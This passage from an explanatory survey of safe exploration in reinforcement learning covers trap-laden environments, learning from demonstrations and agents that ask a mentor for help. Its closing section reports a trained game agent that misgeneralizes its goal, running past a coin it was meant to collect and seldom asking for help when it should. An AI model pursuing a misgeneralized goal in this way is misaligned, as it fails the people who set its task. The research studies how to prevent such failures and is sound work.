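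Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. They also ran three asymptotically optimal agents in a grid of 100 cells, and the agents explored until they fell into a trap. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap, which deducted 30 points per step forever.

The theorem concerns an unlimited future and doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. It also covers only agents that rule nothing out. R-max is guaranteed to behave well only in finite MDPs, so after m tries it can rule out that the next pull will be different, and its danger comes from the first m tries. Losing access to destruction also isn't always bad for an agent, since someone might have put a fence along the cliff. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that for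 an advanced agent in the real world, as for a person, being unable to do so implies a great loss of ability.

An agent can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the promise. As a child, one of the paper's three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An agent that maximises its expected reward under a prior over possible worlds can likewise leave a possibility untested. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the change never coming. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action on the first step is worth at least 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it raises the probability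 that the change will never come to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the change comes at step 1,000, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

### The pessimist that never finds out

A pessimist that learns alone gives up much sooner. Suppose an agent is free to choose any action but values each one at the lowest figure its data allow. It works in the room. By the Hoeffding margin used earlier, the lower limit on its average reward from working is 0.378 after 100 steps and 0.488 after 10,000. The lower limit for the door stays at 0, because working produces no data about the door. The agent therefore becomes steadily more certain that it should stay, whether the door leads to the pit or to the better room.

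A pessimist can miss better rewards even where nothing is dangerous. Suppose that instead of the door, the agent has five jobs that it can take up or drop at any time, paying 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 per step. A pessimist that starts with the first job keeps it forever because it expects 0 from the others. An optimist tries all five and settles on the best. Pessimism protects the agent from traps only by making it avoid everything unfamiliar, most of which may be harmless.

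Some learners assume an action will fail until they have seen it succeed, like the mistake-bound learner that predicted "shut" for every setting of the lock. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison write in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* that such defaults "would be catastrophic in the autonomous case", because the agent would never explore the places where the default is wrong. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) shows that the same defaults can work when a teacher demonstrates the task, because the teacher's runs supply the experience that the agent would not have sought.

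### What has to come from elsewhere

An agent cannot use trial and error to decide whether to open the door, so it needs another basis for the decision. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions theorists have used into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge of what is safe, or the agent can get outside help.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a recoverability condition that requires only that an agent following the optimal policy could recover, whereas ergodicity requires that the agent eventually return to its start whatever it does. With the ladder in the pit, even an R-max-style agent that opens the door loses only 0.95. But the agent, or whoever deploys it, has to know about the ladder before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an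 arm but not their neck.

A designer can give R-max prior knowledge through the upper bounds U(s,a) that it accepts. If the designer sets the bound for the door at 4, the agent keeps working. If the designer is wrong and the better room is there, the agent never enters it, just as a pessimist never would. More refined methods start with actions the designer knows are safe and cautiously expand that set.

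The agent can also ask someone. At even odds, an agent that must decide alone does best to work, which is worth 5. An agent that learns the truth first gets 9 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 7, so a reliable answer is worth 2 to it. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge needed to avoid the traps. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the algorithm, either by writing a formal specification or by keeping a person involved while the agent learns. She favours the second, because much of what people know is intuitive and hard to write down.

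## Can a teacher's demonstrations replace optimistic exploration?

In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns from records of a teacher who can already do the task. These records cover the states that matter for the task and usually avoid traps. Unlike an offline learner, the agent can keep acting after the demonstration. It also sees rewards, which an imitator does not, so it can end up doing better than its teacher.

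### Start from a teacher and learn from the failures

Abbeel and Ng thought E3 was too dangerous for their helicopter, so they proposed a loop without any exploration step. The agent knows the rewards but not how actions change the state, and each trial lasts H steps.

1. The teacher performs the task in a number of trials. The agent records the states and actions and averages the teacher's total reward.
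2. The agent fits a model to all the data so far. It uses observed frequencies if the states are finite in number, and linear regression if the state is a list of continuous quantities.
3. It computes the policy that earns the most in this model.
4. It runs that policy for a number of trials in the real world and records what happens.
5. If the average reward is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the failed trials to the data and goes back to step 2.

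Every trial is therefore the agent's best attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng think a client who pays for each experiment will accept this more readily than a long series of tests meant only to gather data. Control engineers already use a similar loop. When a controller works in the simulator but fails on the machine, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure.

### Why the failures run out

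The proof rests on two facts:

- Once the teacher has given enough demonstrations, the model predicts the value of the teacher's policy accurately in every later round.
- The agent can visit badly modelled state-action pairs only a limited number of times, because each visit adds data about them.

Suppose the teacher earns 8 per trial and the agent's new policy earns only 6. The agent could have chosen the teacher's policy in step 3, so the model must have predicted a reward of about 8 or more for the policy it chose instead. The model's prediction for the teacher is accurate, so it must overestimate the reward of the agent's policy. By the simulation lemma, that policy must then have some minimum chance of visiting a badly modelled pair, which is at least 1 in 160 per trial when α = 1, H = 10 and rewards are at most 1. Every failed round is therefore likely to improve the model somewhere,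 and the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

The model must stay accurate about the teacher after the agent has added its own, different data. This is easy with a finite table, since trying a state-action pair again only improves the estimate for that pair. In a regression, every data point affects the same weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore treat the later data as if an adversary had chosen it. After enough demonstrations, the true weights fit the teacher's data much better than any weights that mispredict the teacher's behaviour. The chance that noise in the later data cancels this advantage falls exponentially with the size of the advantage.

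The formulas give numbers as impractical as R-max's. With ten states, two actions, the settings above and a 5 per cent chance of failure, they require about 17 trillion demonstrations and allow about 8 trillion rounds.

### What the guarantee covers

The agent ends with a policy that earns at least the teacher's reward minus α, which may be less than the best possible reward. If the teacher in the room with the closed door always works, the agent can stop as soon as it works too, even if the better room is behind the door.

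The teacher need not be good, though. Abbeel and Ng note that the proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, as are bad ones that happen to pass through the good parts of the world.

The proof also gives the same guarantee whatever the model assumes about state-action pairs that nobody has tried. The agent behaves much like R-max if the model assumes they are excellent, and stays close to what the teacher did if it assumes they are worthless.

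However, none of these steps rules out a harmful trial. Suppose the teacher always works and the fitted model predicts a high reward behind the door, so the best plan in the model is to open it. If the pit is there, the agent falls in, earns 0, adds the failure to its data and works in the next trial. Under the theorem, this is one failed round among many, because each trial ends after H steps and the next one starts afresh. That doesn't help an agent that cannot start again. Abbeel and Ng instead base their case for safety on experience, saying that policies that aim to do the task well "tend to be more benign" than policies that aim to explore.

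### Demonstrations only after a poor attempt

Abbeel and Ng's teacher gives all the demonstrations before the agent has tried anything. In the protocol that Walsh and colleagues published in 2010, the agent first runs an episode from some starting state. If the teacher could have done better, the teacher may then supply a trace, a record of the states, actions and rewards of its own run from the same start. The trace need not contain the state in which the agent went wrong. The agent succeeds if the number of traces that come from a policy worth at least ε more than its own is polynomial in the size of the problem.

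The agent learns its model with a mistake-bounded predictor, which always makes a prediction instead of answering ⊥ ("I don't know"). With high probability, its error exceeds a set tolerance only a polynomial number of times. This kind of predictor extends the older mistake-bound learner to noisy data, and a designer can build one from any KWIK learner. The agent plans as if the predictions were correct, which would be a poor idea without a teacher.

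The proof extends the explore-or-exploit argument with a third possibility. In each episode, one of the following happens:

- *Explore.* The model is wrong about the agent's own policy, so the agent is likely to run into a pair that it predicts badly.
- *Exploit.* The agent does at least nearly as well as the teacher.
- *Explain.* The model is right about the agent's policy, but the teacher does clearly better. The teacher's trace is then likely to contain a pair that the agent predicts badly.

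To see the reasoning behind "explain", suppose the agent works, expects 5 and gets 5, while the teacher opens the door and gets 9. The agent chose the best plan in its model, so the model values the teacher's plan at 5 or less. Since that plan is really worth 9, the model must be wrong about something along the teacher's route, and a trace of that route will show what. Exploring and explaining both use up some of the limited number of mistakes the learner is allowed, so they can't go on for long, and after that the agent matches its teacher.

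### The combination lock

*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about Abbeel and Ng's paper, notes that when a task requires one particular sequence of actions, a novice may be able to memorise it after a single demonstration. Finding the sequence by accident takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with its length.

Walsh and colleagues make this precise with a combination lock like the one described earlier. An agent alone may need 2ⁿ tries to open a lock with n switches, but it learns far more from a setting that works than from one that fails. If all the switches matter, one trace is enough. If some don't, the agent at first requires the exact setting it saw, and each later trace that opens the lock with a switch in the other position removes at least one false requirement. Walsh and colleagues' limit is n traces, one for each switch that doesn't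 matter.

The same idea works where an action has both a hidden condition and an uncertain effect. Walsh and colleagues describe a world of toy blocks in which the agent can put a block down only if it is holding the block and the target is clear, and the action then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The condition is a conjunction, like the lock, so learning it calls for a teacher. A KWIK learner can estimate the success rate as it would the bias of a coin. The two learners can work side by side because an unmet condition produces a distinct failure signal, which shows which of them should learn from each outcome. If the agent's conditions are so strict that it sees no way to reach the goal, it acts at random until the episode ends, and the teacher then steps in.

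### Taxis, blocks and a Lego robot

Walsh and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid had to learn how to get around and when it could pick up and drop off a passenger. With 4 to 7 traces per run, the apprentice reached optimal behaviour sooner than DOORMAX, a KWIK-based agent that learned by itself.

In the second, with three blocks, the agent also had unreliable versions of its actions, which did nothing 80 per cent of the time. An apprentice with an optimal teacher learned the conditions and how to avoid the unreliable actions from one trace, or from two when there were four blocks. Another apprentice eventually behaved optimally even though its teacher used the unreliable actions half the time. A KWIK agent that had to learn both the conditions and the probabilities without a teacher needed far more exploration.

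The third was the taxi task on a physical Lego robot. A person steered the robot by hand to produce the traces. The designers told the robot which conditions it might meet, and it had to learn what its actions did in each. It received a trace after each episode until it had completed the task twice on its own from random starting points.

| Setting | Conditions to learn | Traces | Learning steps |
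|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of walls given in advance | 6 | 5 | 159 |
| Effects of walls to be learned | 60 | 10 | 516 |

With ten times as many conditions, the robot needed only twice as many traces. The experiment did not include a robot learning alone for comparison, and the result depended partly on the list of conditions the designers supplied.

### Learners that mix ⊥ and mistakes

An apprentice that always trusts its predictions can need too many demonstrations. In a plain table of states and actions, it never explores beyond what the traces have shown, so the teacher may have to demonstrate nearly every state-action pair. A KWIK agent would learn the same table without any traces, but it does badly on the combination lock. An agent that did well on both problems would need a learner that sometimes answers ⊥ and sometimes makes mistakes.

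Sayedi and colleagues worked out how the two trade off. Take the earlier rope with 1,001 possible capacities, where a learner that may never be wrong can have to answer ⊥ 1,000 times. Now allow the learner one mistake. For each weight, it counts how many of the remaining capacities would make the rope hold and how many would make it break. If the smaller group has at least 32 members, it answers ⊥, and the observation removes at least 32 candidates. Otherwise it predicts with the larger group. If that turns out wrong, fewer than 32 candidates remain, and it can finish without another mistake. This takes at most about 63 ⊥ answers, and a threshold that adjusts as candidates disappear brings the number down to about 45. With k mistakes and |H| candidates, the limit is

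(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)),

or about 30 when k = 2.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011) built an agent on learners of this kind. Where the learner outputs ⊥, the agent assumes the highest possible reward, as R-max does, and explores. Everywhere else it uses the learner's predictions, including cautious defaults such as "the lock stays shut", and relies on the teacher to correct them. The aim is to keep the number of traces low, while the number of poor steps the agent takes on its own only has to stay polynomial, on the view that a teacher's time is much more valuable than an agent's.

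The teacher also has to know when a trace would help. An agent that does badly because it is too optimistic will discover its error by acting. If it expects an action to work until it has seen that action fail, a trace of successful actions teaches it nothing. So before each episode, the agent tells the teacher what value it expects to get.

### One episode of the rule

The teacher gives a trace if the agent's expected value is below

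V_T − ((k − 1)/k) × ε,

where V_T is the value of the teacher's policy and the learned values are accurate to ε/k once the learners have enough data. Take ε = 1 and k = 2, and put a lock with 20 switches on the closed door. Each attempt sets all the switches at once, takes one step and pays nothing. The better room is behind the door, and the teacher knows the combination, so with γ = 0.9 the teacher's policy is worth 9.

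1. The agent's learner predicts that every setting leaves the door shut. Its best plan is to work, so it sends the number 5.
2. The teacher compares this with 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Since 5 is lower, the teacher gives a trace.
3. The trace shows the setting, the door opening and a reward of 1 per step beyond it. The agent updates its model.
4. The agent now plans to open the door itself. In the next episode it sends 9, and the teacher does nothing.

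If the agent sends 8.5 or more and is right to within 0.5, it will get at least 8, which is within ε of the teacher. If it is wrong by more than that, it will probably meet something it has modelled badly and learn from it. If it sends less than 8.5, its model must undervalue the teacher's policy, so a trace will probably contain something new. Only this undervaluing can trigger a trace. ⊥ answers never cause undervaluing, because the agent replaces them with the highest reward. The number of traces therefore depends only on how many pessimistic mistakes the learners make.

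Without the lock, the agent would have answered ⊥ about the reward behind the door and sent the teacher 9. The teacher would not have given a demonstration, and the agent would have learned the reward by opening the door itself.

Now suppose the pit is behind the unlocked door. The teacher knows this and works, so V_T is 5 and the threshold is 4.5. The agent still sends 9, which is above the threshold, so the teacher holds back and the agent falls in. The rule keeps the teacher from stepping in when the agent is overconfident. This saves the teacher's time when each episode starts afresh, but it is backwards in a world with traps, where a teacher who wanted to prevent harm would step in when the agent's number was much too high.

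Walsh and colleagues show that the teacher can also decide when to help without the agent sending a number. The teacher watches for a polynomial number of episodes, long enough for the agent to learn what it can alone, and then gives a trace if the agent's average reward is still too low.

### What the optimist and the pessimist each missed

Walsh and colleagues compared this mixed agent with a purely optimistic agent built on KWIK learners and with an apprentice that trusted all its predictions. In the blocks world, the teacher again used the unreliable actions half the time.

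The optimist always expected to do well, so it never received a trace and spent its time testing possible conditions for its actions. The trusting apprentice learned the conditions from its first trace but kept receiving traces for several more episodes, because it would not try actions often enough to learn their success rates alone. The mixed agent learned the conditions from one trace and learned the success rates by itself, faster than the trusting apprentice did. It received further traces in only 2 of 30 runs, after unlucky samples had made its estimates too low.

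The other test was a version of Wumpus World, a game with a monster called the wumpus, played on a row of five locations. The agent loses 5 points for a live wumpus and earns 2 for picking a berry. The chance of killing the wumpus with an arrow depends on the exact positions of the agent and the wumpus. The teacher hunted perfectly but ignored the berries.

| Agent | What it learned | What it missed |
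|---|---|---|
| Pure optimist | Little, after long exploration | How to hunt |
| Trusting apprentice | To hunt, quickly | The berries, in most runs |
| Mixed agent | To hunt and to pick berries | – |

The mixed agent explored the rewards first and found the berries. Its expected value then fell to what berries alone would provide. This drop prompted the teacher's demonstrations, mostly between the second and tenth episodes, and the agent learned to hunt from them. It ended up outperforming its teacher. The designers chose in advance to make it optimistic about rewards and cautious about the effects of actions, and the result depends on that choice suiting the game.

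### Hybrid reinforcement learning

The question is more general in hybrid reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed record of data, from a teacher or any other source, and can also act. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple method in which the agent pools the record with its own data, chooses its policy optimistically while learning, and finally returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value estimate.

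The goal determines what the record must cover. If only the final policy matters, the record should cover the best policy. N₀ recorded runs are then equivalent to N₀/C extra episodes, where C is a coverage coefficient for that policy. With 10,000 recorded runs and C = 5, an agent that acts for 1,000 episodes does as well as one that acts for 3,000 without the record. Its remaining error is about 58 per cent of what it would be after 1,000 episodes without the record.

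If regret, the reward lost during learning, matters too, the record has to cover bad policies. With data from a perfect teacher alone, regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes, as it does without any data. The agent doesn't know that the teacher is perfect, so it still has to check the alternatives, which the record doesn't cover. In one small simulated world, an agent with a record of optimal behaviour did slightly worse during learning than an agent without one, because it already had plenty of data on the optimal actions and spent more time on the others.

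Demonstrations therefore replace exploration for an agent that only has to match its teacher, but an agent that must be sure of finding the best policy still has to explore. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similarly split regret bound for an agent that starts by copying a teacher. One part applies to regions the demonstrations cover well and shrinks as more demonstrations are added. Another part accounts for the chance that the agent meets a state-action pair they don't cover.

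### Records from a different world

Recorded data may come from a simulator or from before the environment changed. In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent computes two optimistic values for each state-action pair and uses the smaller one. The first value uses only the agent's own data, and the second uses the pooled data plus an allowance for how much the two environments may differ.

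Suppose H = 10, the agent has tried a state-action pair 100 times, and the record contains 900 more tries. Ignoring constants, the bonus is 10/√100 = 1 for the agent's own data and 10/√1,000 ≈ 0.32 for the pooled data. If the next-state probabilities may differ by 0.01 in total, the allowance is 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.09, which raises the pooled bonus to 0.41, so the agent uses the pooled data. If they may differ by 0.1, the allowance is 0.9, which raises the pooled bonus to 1.22, so the agent ignores the record. For the final policy, it computes two pessimistic values in the same way and takes the larger.

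The designer has to supply the limit on the difference. Wu and colleagues point out that without this kind of knowledge, no method can guarantee an improvement over acting without the record. In a simulated grid where moves succeed 95 per cent of the time, they tried records from grids where moves succeeded 75, 45 or 25 per cent of the time. Their agent lost less reward than one without a record in every case. An agent that always relied on the record could do worse than one without it when the grids differed greatly.

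Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, reach a similar result for worlds with too many states to list. Their agent also keeps two estimates and falls back on its own data when the record is unhelpful. The better the record's coverage, the more the two worlds can differ before the record stops being useful.

### Robot arms and borrowed starting points

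*Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared many ways of using demonstrations on simulated robot arms that had to push, pick up and stack cubes. Drawing half of each training batch from the demonstrations, or starting from a policy that copies them, consistently beat more elaborate pretraining with offline reinforcement learning. One reason is that pessimistic pretraining can leave the agent with value estimates that are far too low, which it must correct before it can improve. Each task had 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, compared with at most ten for the Lego robot. The demonstrations came from an agent that had trained for over a million steps, so a good deal of exploration had taken place before the learner started.

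A few demonstrations can be enough if the agent can start from any state. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025), the agent begins its practice runs from states that the expert visited. With 500 recorded steps from three demonstrations, it matched or beat other hybrid methods that had 15 times as much expert data. This requires a simulator that can be set to any state, so no mistake made in it is permanent.

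*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that looks towards health care and online education, warns that when the record covers only part of the world, the agent may be too cautious at first, or it may explore the missing regions aggressively, which can be unsafe. It adds that most of the results it covers come only from simulated robot control.

A record can make the second danger worse, as the closed door example shows. If an R-max agent starts with a long record of a teacher who always worked, it treats working as known from the start, while the door still has its full optimistic value. The agent therefore opens the door on its first step, whereas without the record it might have worked m times first. The record contains only the teacher's actions, so it leaves out any good reason the teacher had for never touching the door.

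## Can an agent ask for help instead of acting in unfamiliar situations?

A record leaves out the teacher's reasons, but a teacher who is present can show the agent what to do. This teacher, or mentor, is a person or program that the agent can consult or hand control to while it is acting. KWIK-Rmax responds to ⊥ ("I don't know") by trying the action, whereas the agents below consult the mentor instead of acting.

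In the room with the closed door, asking for help once can be enough. Suppose the mentor knows what is behind the door and always takes the best action, and the agent lets the mentor take its first step. If the mentor opens the door, the agent is in the better room. If the mentor works, the agent learns that the pit is there and works from then on. At even odds, the agent gains the extra 2 that a reliable answer is worth, and it never falls in. Theorists have also studied mentors whose actions reveal less and worlds where new doors keep appearing.

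### Handing over the risky step

Kosoy calls her version delegative reinforcement learning. On each round the agent either acts or plays ⊥. After ⊥ the mentor acts in its place, and the agent observes the mentor's action and the new state. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each with an MDP and a description of how the mentor would behave in it. The mentor must be "ε-sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never enters a trap and, in each state, has a probability above ε of taking some action that is best in the long run.

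1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after every step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

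A sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so an action the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe under all of them.

Suppose the better room and the pit are equally likely, η is 0.05, and the mentor opens the door half the time if the better room is there and never if the pit is. When the agent draws the better-room hypothesis, it wants to open the door. The mentor would never open it if the pit were there, so the agent delegates. If the mentor opens the door, the agent learns that the better room is there. If the mentor works instead, the probability of the better room falls to 1/3. After five such answers it is 1/33, which is below η, so the agent discards the hypothesis and works without asking again. If the mentor opened a good door only one time in ten, this would take 28 answers. The agent can also be wrong to discard the hypothesis, because a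 mentor who opens a good door half the time will work five times in a row with probability 1/32. In that case the agent misses the better room but does not fall into a pit.

Kosoy proves that the agent loses at most a share of order (1 − γ)^¼ of the largest possible reward and, with high probability, delegates at most on the order of 1/(1 − γ)^¼ times. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on delegations becomes ten times larger and the bound on the share lost falls to a tenth. Both bounds grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses make them about 32 times larger.

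An agent that always delegated would earn no more than its mentor, and where no action is dangerous, even a mentor who acts at random counts as sane. Kosoy's agent does better, approaching the best possible policy, because it uses the mentor to find out which actions are safe and learns the rest for itself. This requires the agent's finite list of hypotheses to contain the truth about both the world and the mentor.

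### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much larger set of possible worlds. The set can include every world whose probabilities a program can compute, and what happens next can depend on the whole history. The agent also has a set of possible models of the mentor. Values run from 0 to 1, and at each step the agent does the following.

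1. It ranks the world models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share β, for example 95 per cent.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest value in any of these models is highest. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its beliefs and computes X, the value the mentor would get in that world.
4. It adds a random positive number Z to Y. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

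In the door example, working has value 0.5 on this scale and opening the door to the better room has value 0.9. Suppose both worlds are equally likely, the mentor is equally likely to be one who works or one who opens the door, and Z is uniform between 0 and 2. With β at 95 per cent the agent keeps both worlds, so its cautious plan is to work and Y is 0.5. X is 0.9 only if the agent draws both the better room and the mentor who opens the door, which happens one time in four. Z is then small enough one time in five. The agent therefore asks on about one step in 20. If the mentor opens the door, the agent has found the better room. If the mentor works, the agent stops asking, although it still thinks the better room as likely as before, because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world. (The theorems require the rewards the agent actually receives to stay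 above some positive minimum, so the zeros in this example would have to be small positive numbers.)

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help falls to 0. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened before, the agent will with high probability not be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it, as long as a program within the agent's computing limits could recognise it.

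The proof reverses the argument about the curious cat. For any such event, the agent's set contains a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Observations made before the event fit this model as well as they fit the true world, so the model stays in the set if β is high enough. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, hands over to the mentor. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial probability for this model. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent requires a β of at least 99.999999 per cent.

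Good events can be unprecedented too, so the agent mostly has to wait for its mentor to try something new. It can still do better than the mentor, though. If a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. The theorems only describe what happens in the limit, and don't give the number of questions the agent will ask. No computer could run the agent with a rich set of models.

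### How many questions are enough?

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) count how often an agent asks a mentor for help. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of surviving all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the action the mentor takes when asked.

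Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar inputs, which they call local generalisation. If the agent copies the mentor's action from one input to another, the result is worse than the mentor's own choice on the second input by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks few questions can be almost certain to fail. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and there are two actions. In each section, a coin toss has decided which action is safe. The other carries a small risk of catastrophe that rises to 1 in 20,000 at the middle of the section. The agent has a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions, so it asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. In those sections it can only guess, and it makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average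 risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows if the share of rounds in which it asks a question falls to zero.

The agent fails because knowing the right action in one section gives it no information about the next. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn. A sufficient condition is that the class has a mistake-bound learner. In their algorithm, a learner proposes an action on each round. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier input on which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If no such input is close enough, it asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random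 so that the learner keeps receiving corrections.

The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, L is 1 and "close enough" means a distance of 0.001, the agent's risk of catastrophe is at most 2 percentage points above the mentor's. In the room with the door, the agent asks for help on its first step because it has no earlier inputs. If the mentor works, the agent can work alone from then on. If its learner ever proposes opening the door, the agent asks again because it has no record of the mentor doing so in a similar place.

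An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning any reward, and the 2024 paper left open whether one agent could do both in an MDP with traps. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that the same algorithm can do both, even with infinitely many states and no resets. Their proof counts as a "catastrophe" any step where the agent's action takes it to a state that the mentor's action would not have. If the total probability of this over a million steps is 0.001, the agent and the mentor visit nearly the same states, and the agent loses at most about 1,000 of a possible million in reward.

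The number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table leaves out constants.

| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps until the share is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53 per cent | 10⁴⁴ |

The growth comes from having to cover the space with examples, as with Cover-Rmax and its groups of patients. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

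The three approaches ask for different things and promise different things.

| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | A finite list of finite MDPs | Any countable set of models | MDPs with infinitely many states |
| The mentor | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Any policy in the agent's set of models | Any policy in a known, learnable class that generalises locally |
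| The agent does about as well as | The best policy | The mentor, or better | The mentor |
| Questions | Of order 1/(1 − γ)^¼ | Probability falls to 0 at an unknown rate | Of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or overworked

Kosoy's agent is the most exposed to a mentor's mistakes. It assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so a single slip has probability zero under the true hypothesis. The agent then discards that hypothesis, and its safety check no longer protects it. Cohen and Hutter don't assume a mentor who never slips, but their theorem does not prevent the mentor from causing a disaster, which then counts as a precedent. They also point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one that the mentor would never stumble into. This is a reason to make the agent cautious instead of relying on someone to interrupt it.

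Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor runs a small risk on every step, the agent's risk can also add up over time. They argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to abandon the application.

In all these protocols, the mentor answers before anything else happens. If the answer takes time, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. In the room it can work, though if the answer takes ten steps to arrive, the question is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.7 instead of 2. A helicopter in mid-air may have no safe action like this, in which case waiting for the mentor is itself a risk. Plaut and colleagues list the absence of a mentor among the problems they have not solved.

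If a mentor must answer on half of all steps, the agent saves the mentor little work. *Learning to Trust* (2025), which studies agents whose advisers vary in reliability, warns that too many requests can also make the advice worse. It penalizes the agent for each question and sets a maximum number. Once the agent reaches that limit, it must act alone, which can end badly if new situations keep coming, as the example with the 10,000 sections shows.

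### Predicting people only where the prediction is reliable

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, saw a use for KWIK learning before most of these results. The 2016 post *reliable prediction* considers a powerful but unreliable system that predicts how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. In high-stakes settings, the questions may not resemble the training data, and one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. The post proposes using the predictions only where they are reliable and asking the person otherwise.

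The post gives an example with 100 experts, at least one of which predicts well. For each question, the learner compares the probabilities given by the experts that have done well so far. If they agree to within ε, it outputs one of them. Otherwise it answers ⊥, sees the person's answer and uses it to score the experts. A KWIK learner takes questions as they come, whereas an ordinary active learner asks about whatever it finds most ambiguous and can end up asking strange questions that teach it little.

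This adapts the earlier enumeration method to uncertain answers, and the learner also cannot notice an error that all its experts share. The post stresses the other obstacle, that KWIK learners for richer classes are hard to find.

### Agents that fail to notice

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The measure of similarity must also suit the task. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray look nearly the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would mislead the agent.

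In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show how a neural agent can run past the goal it was trained to reach. They trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right. They then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places, and let it ask a second agent, trained on the new levels, what to do next. Without help, the first agent tends to run past the coin to the right-hand wall.

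Asking for help when unsure of its action improved the agent's results. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked about as well as asking at random, and those requests were unrelated to the coin's position.

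To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the new levels to decide when to ask. This isn't a practical method, but it gives an upper limit. The policy given the game's images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was on the screen and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the first agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was on the screen (6.1 per cent) than when it wasn't (13.4 per cent). It had learned to ask near ledges. The agent had never needed the coin in training, and its features apparently did not represent it, so nothing computed from them could show that the coin had moved.

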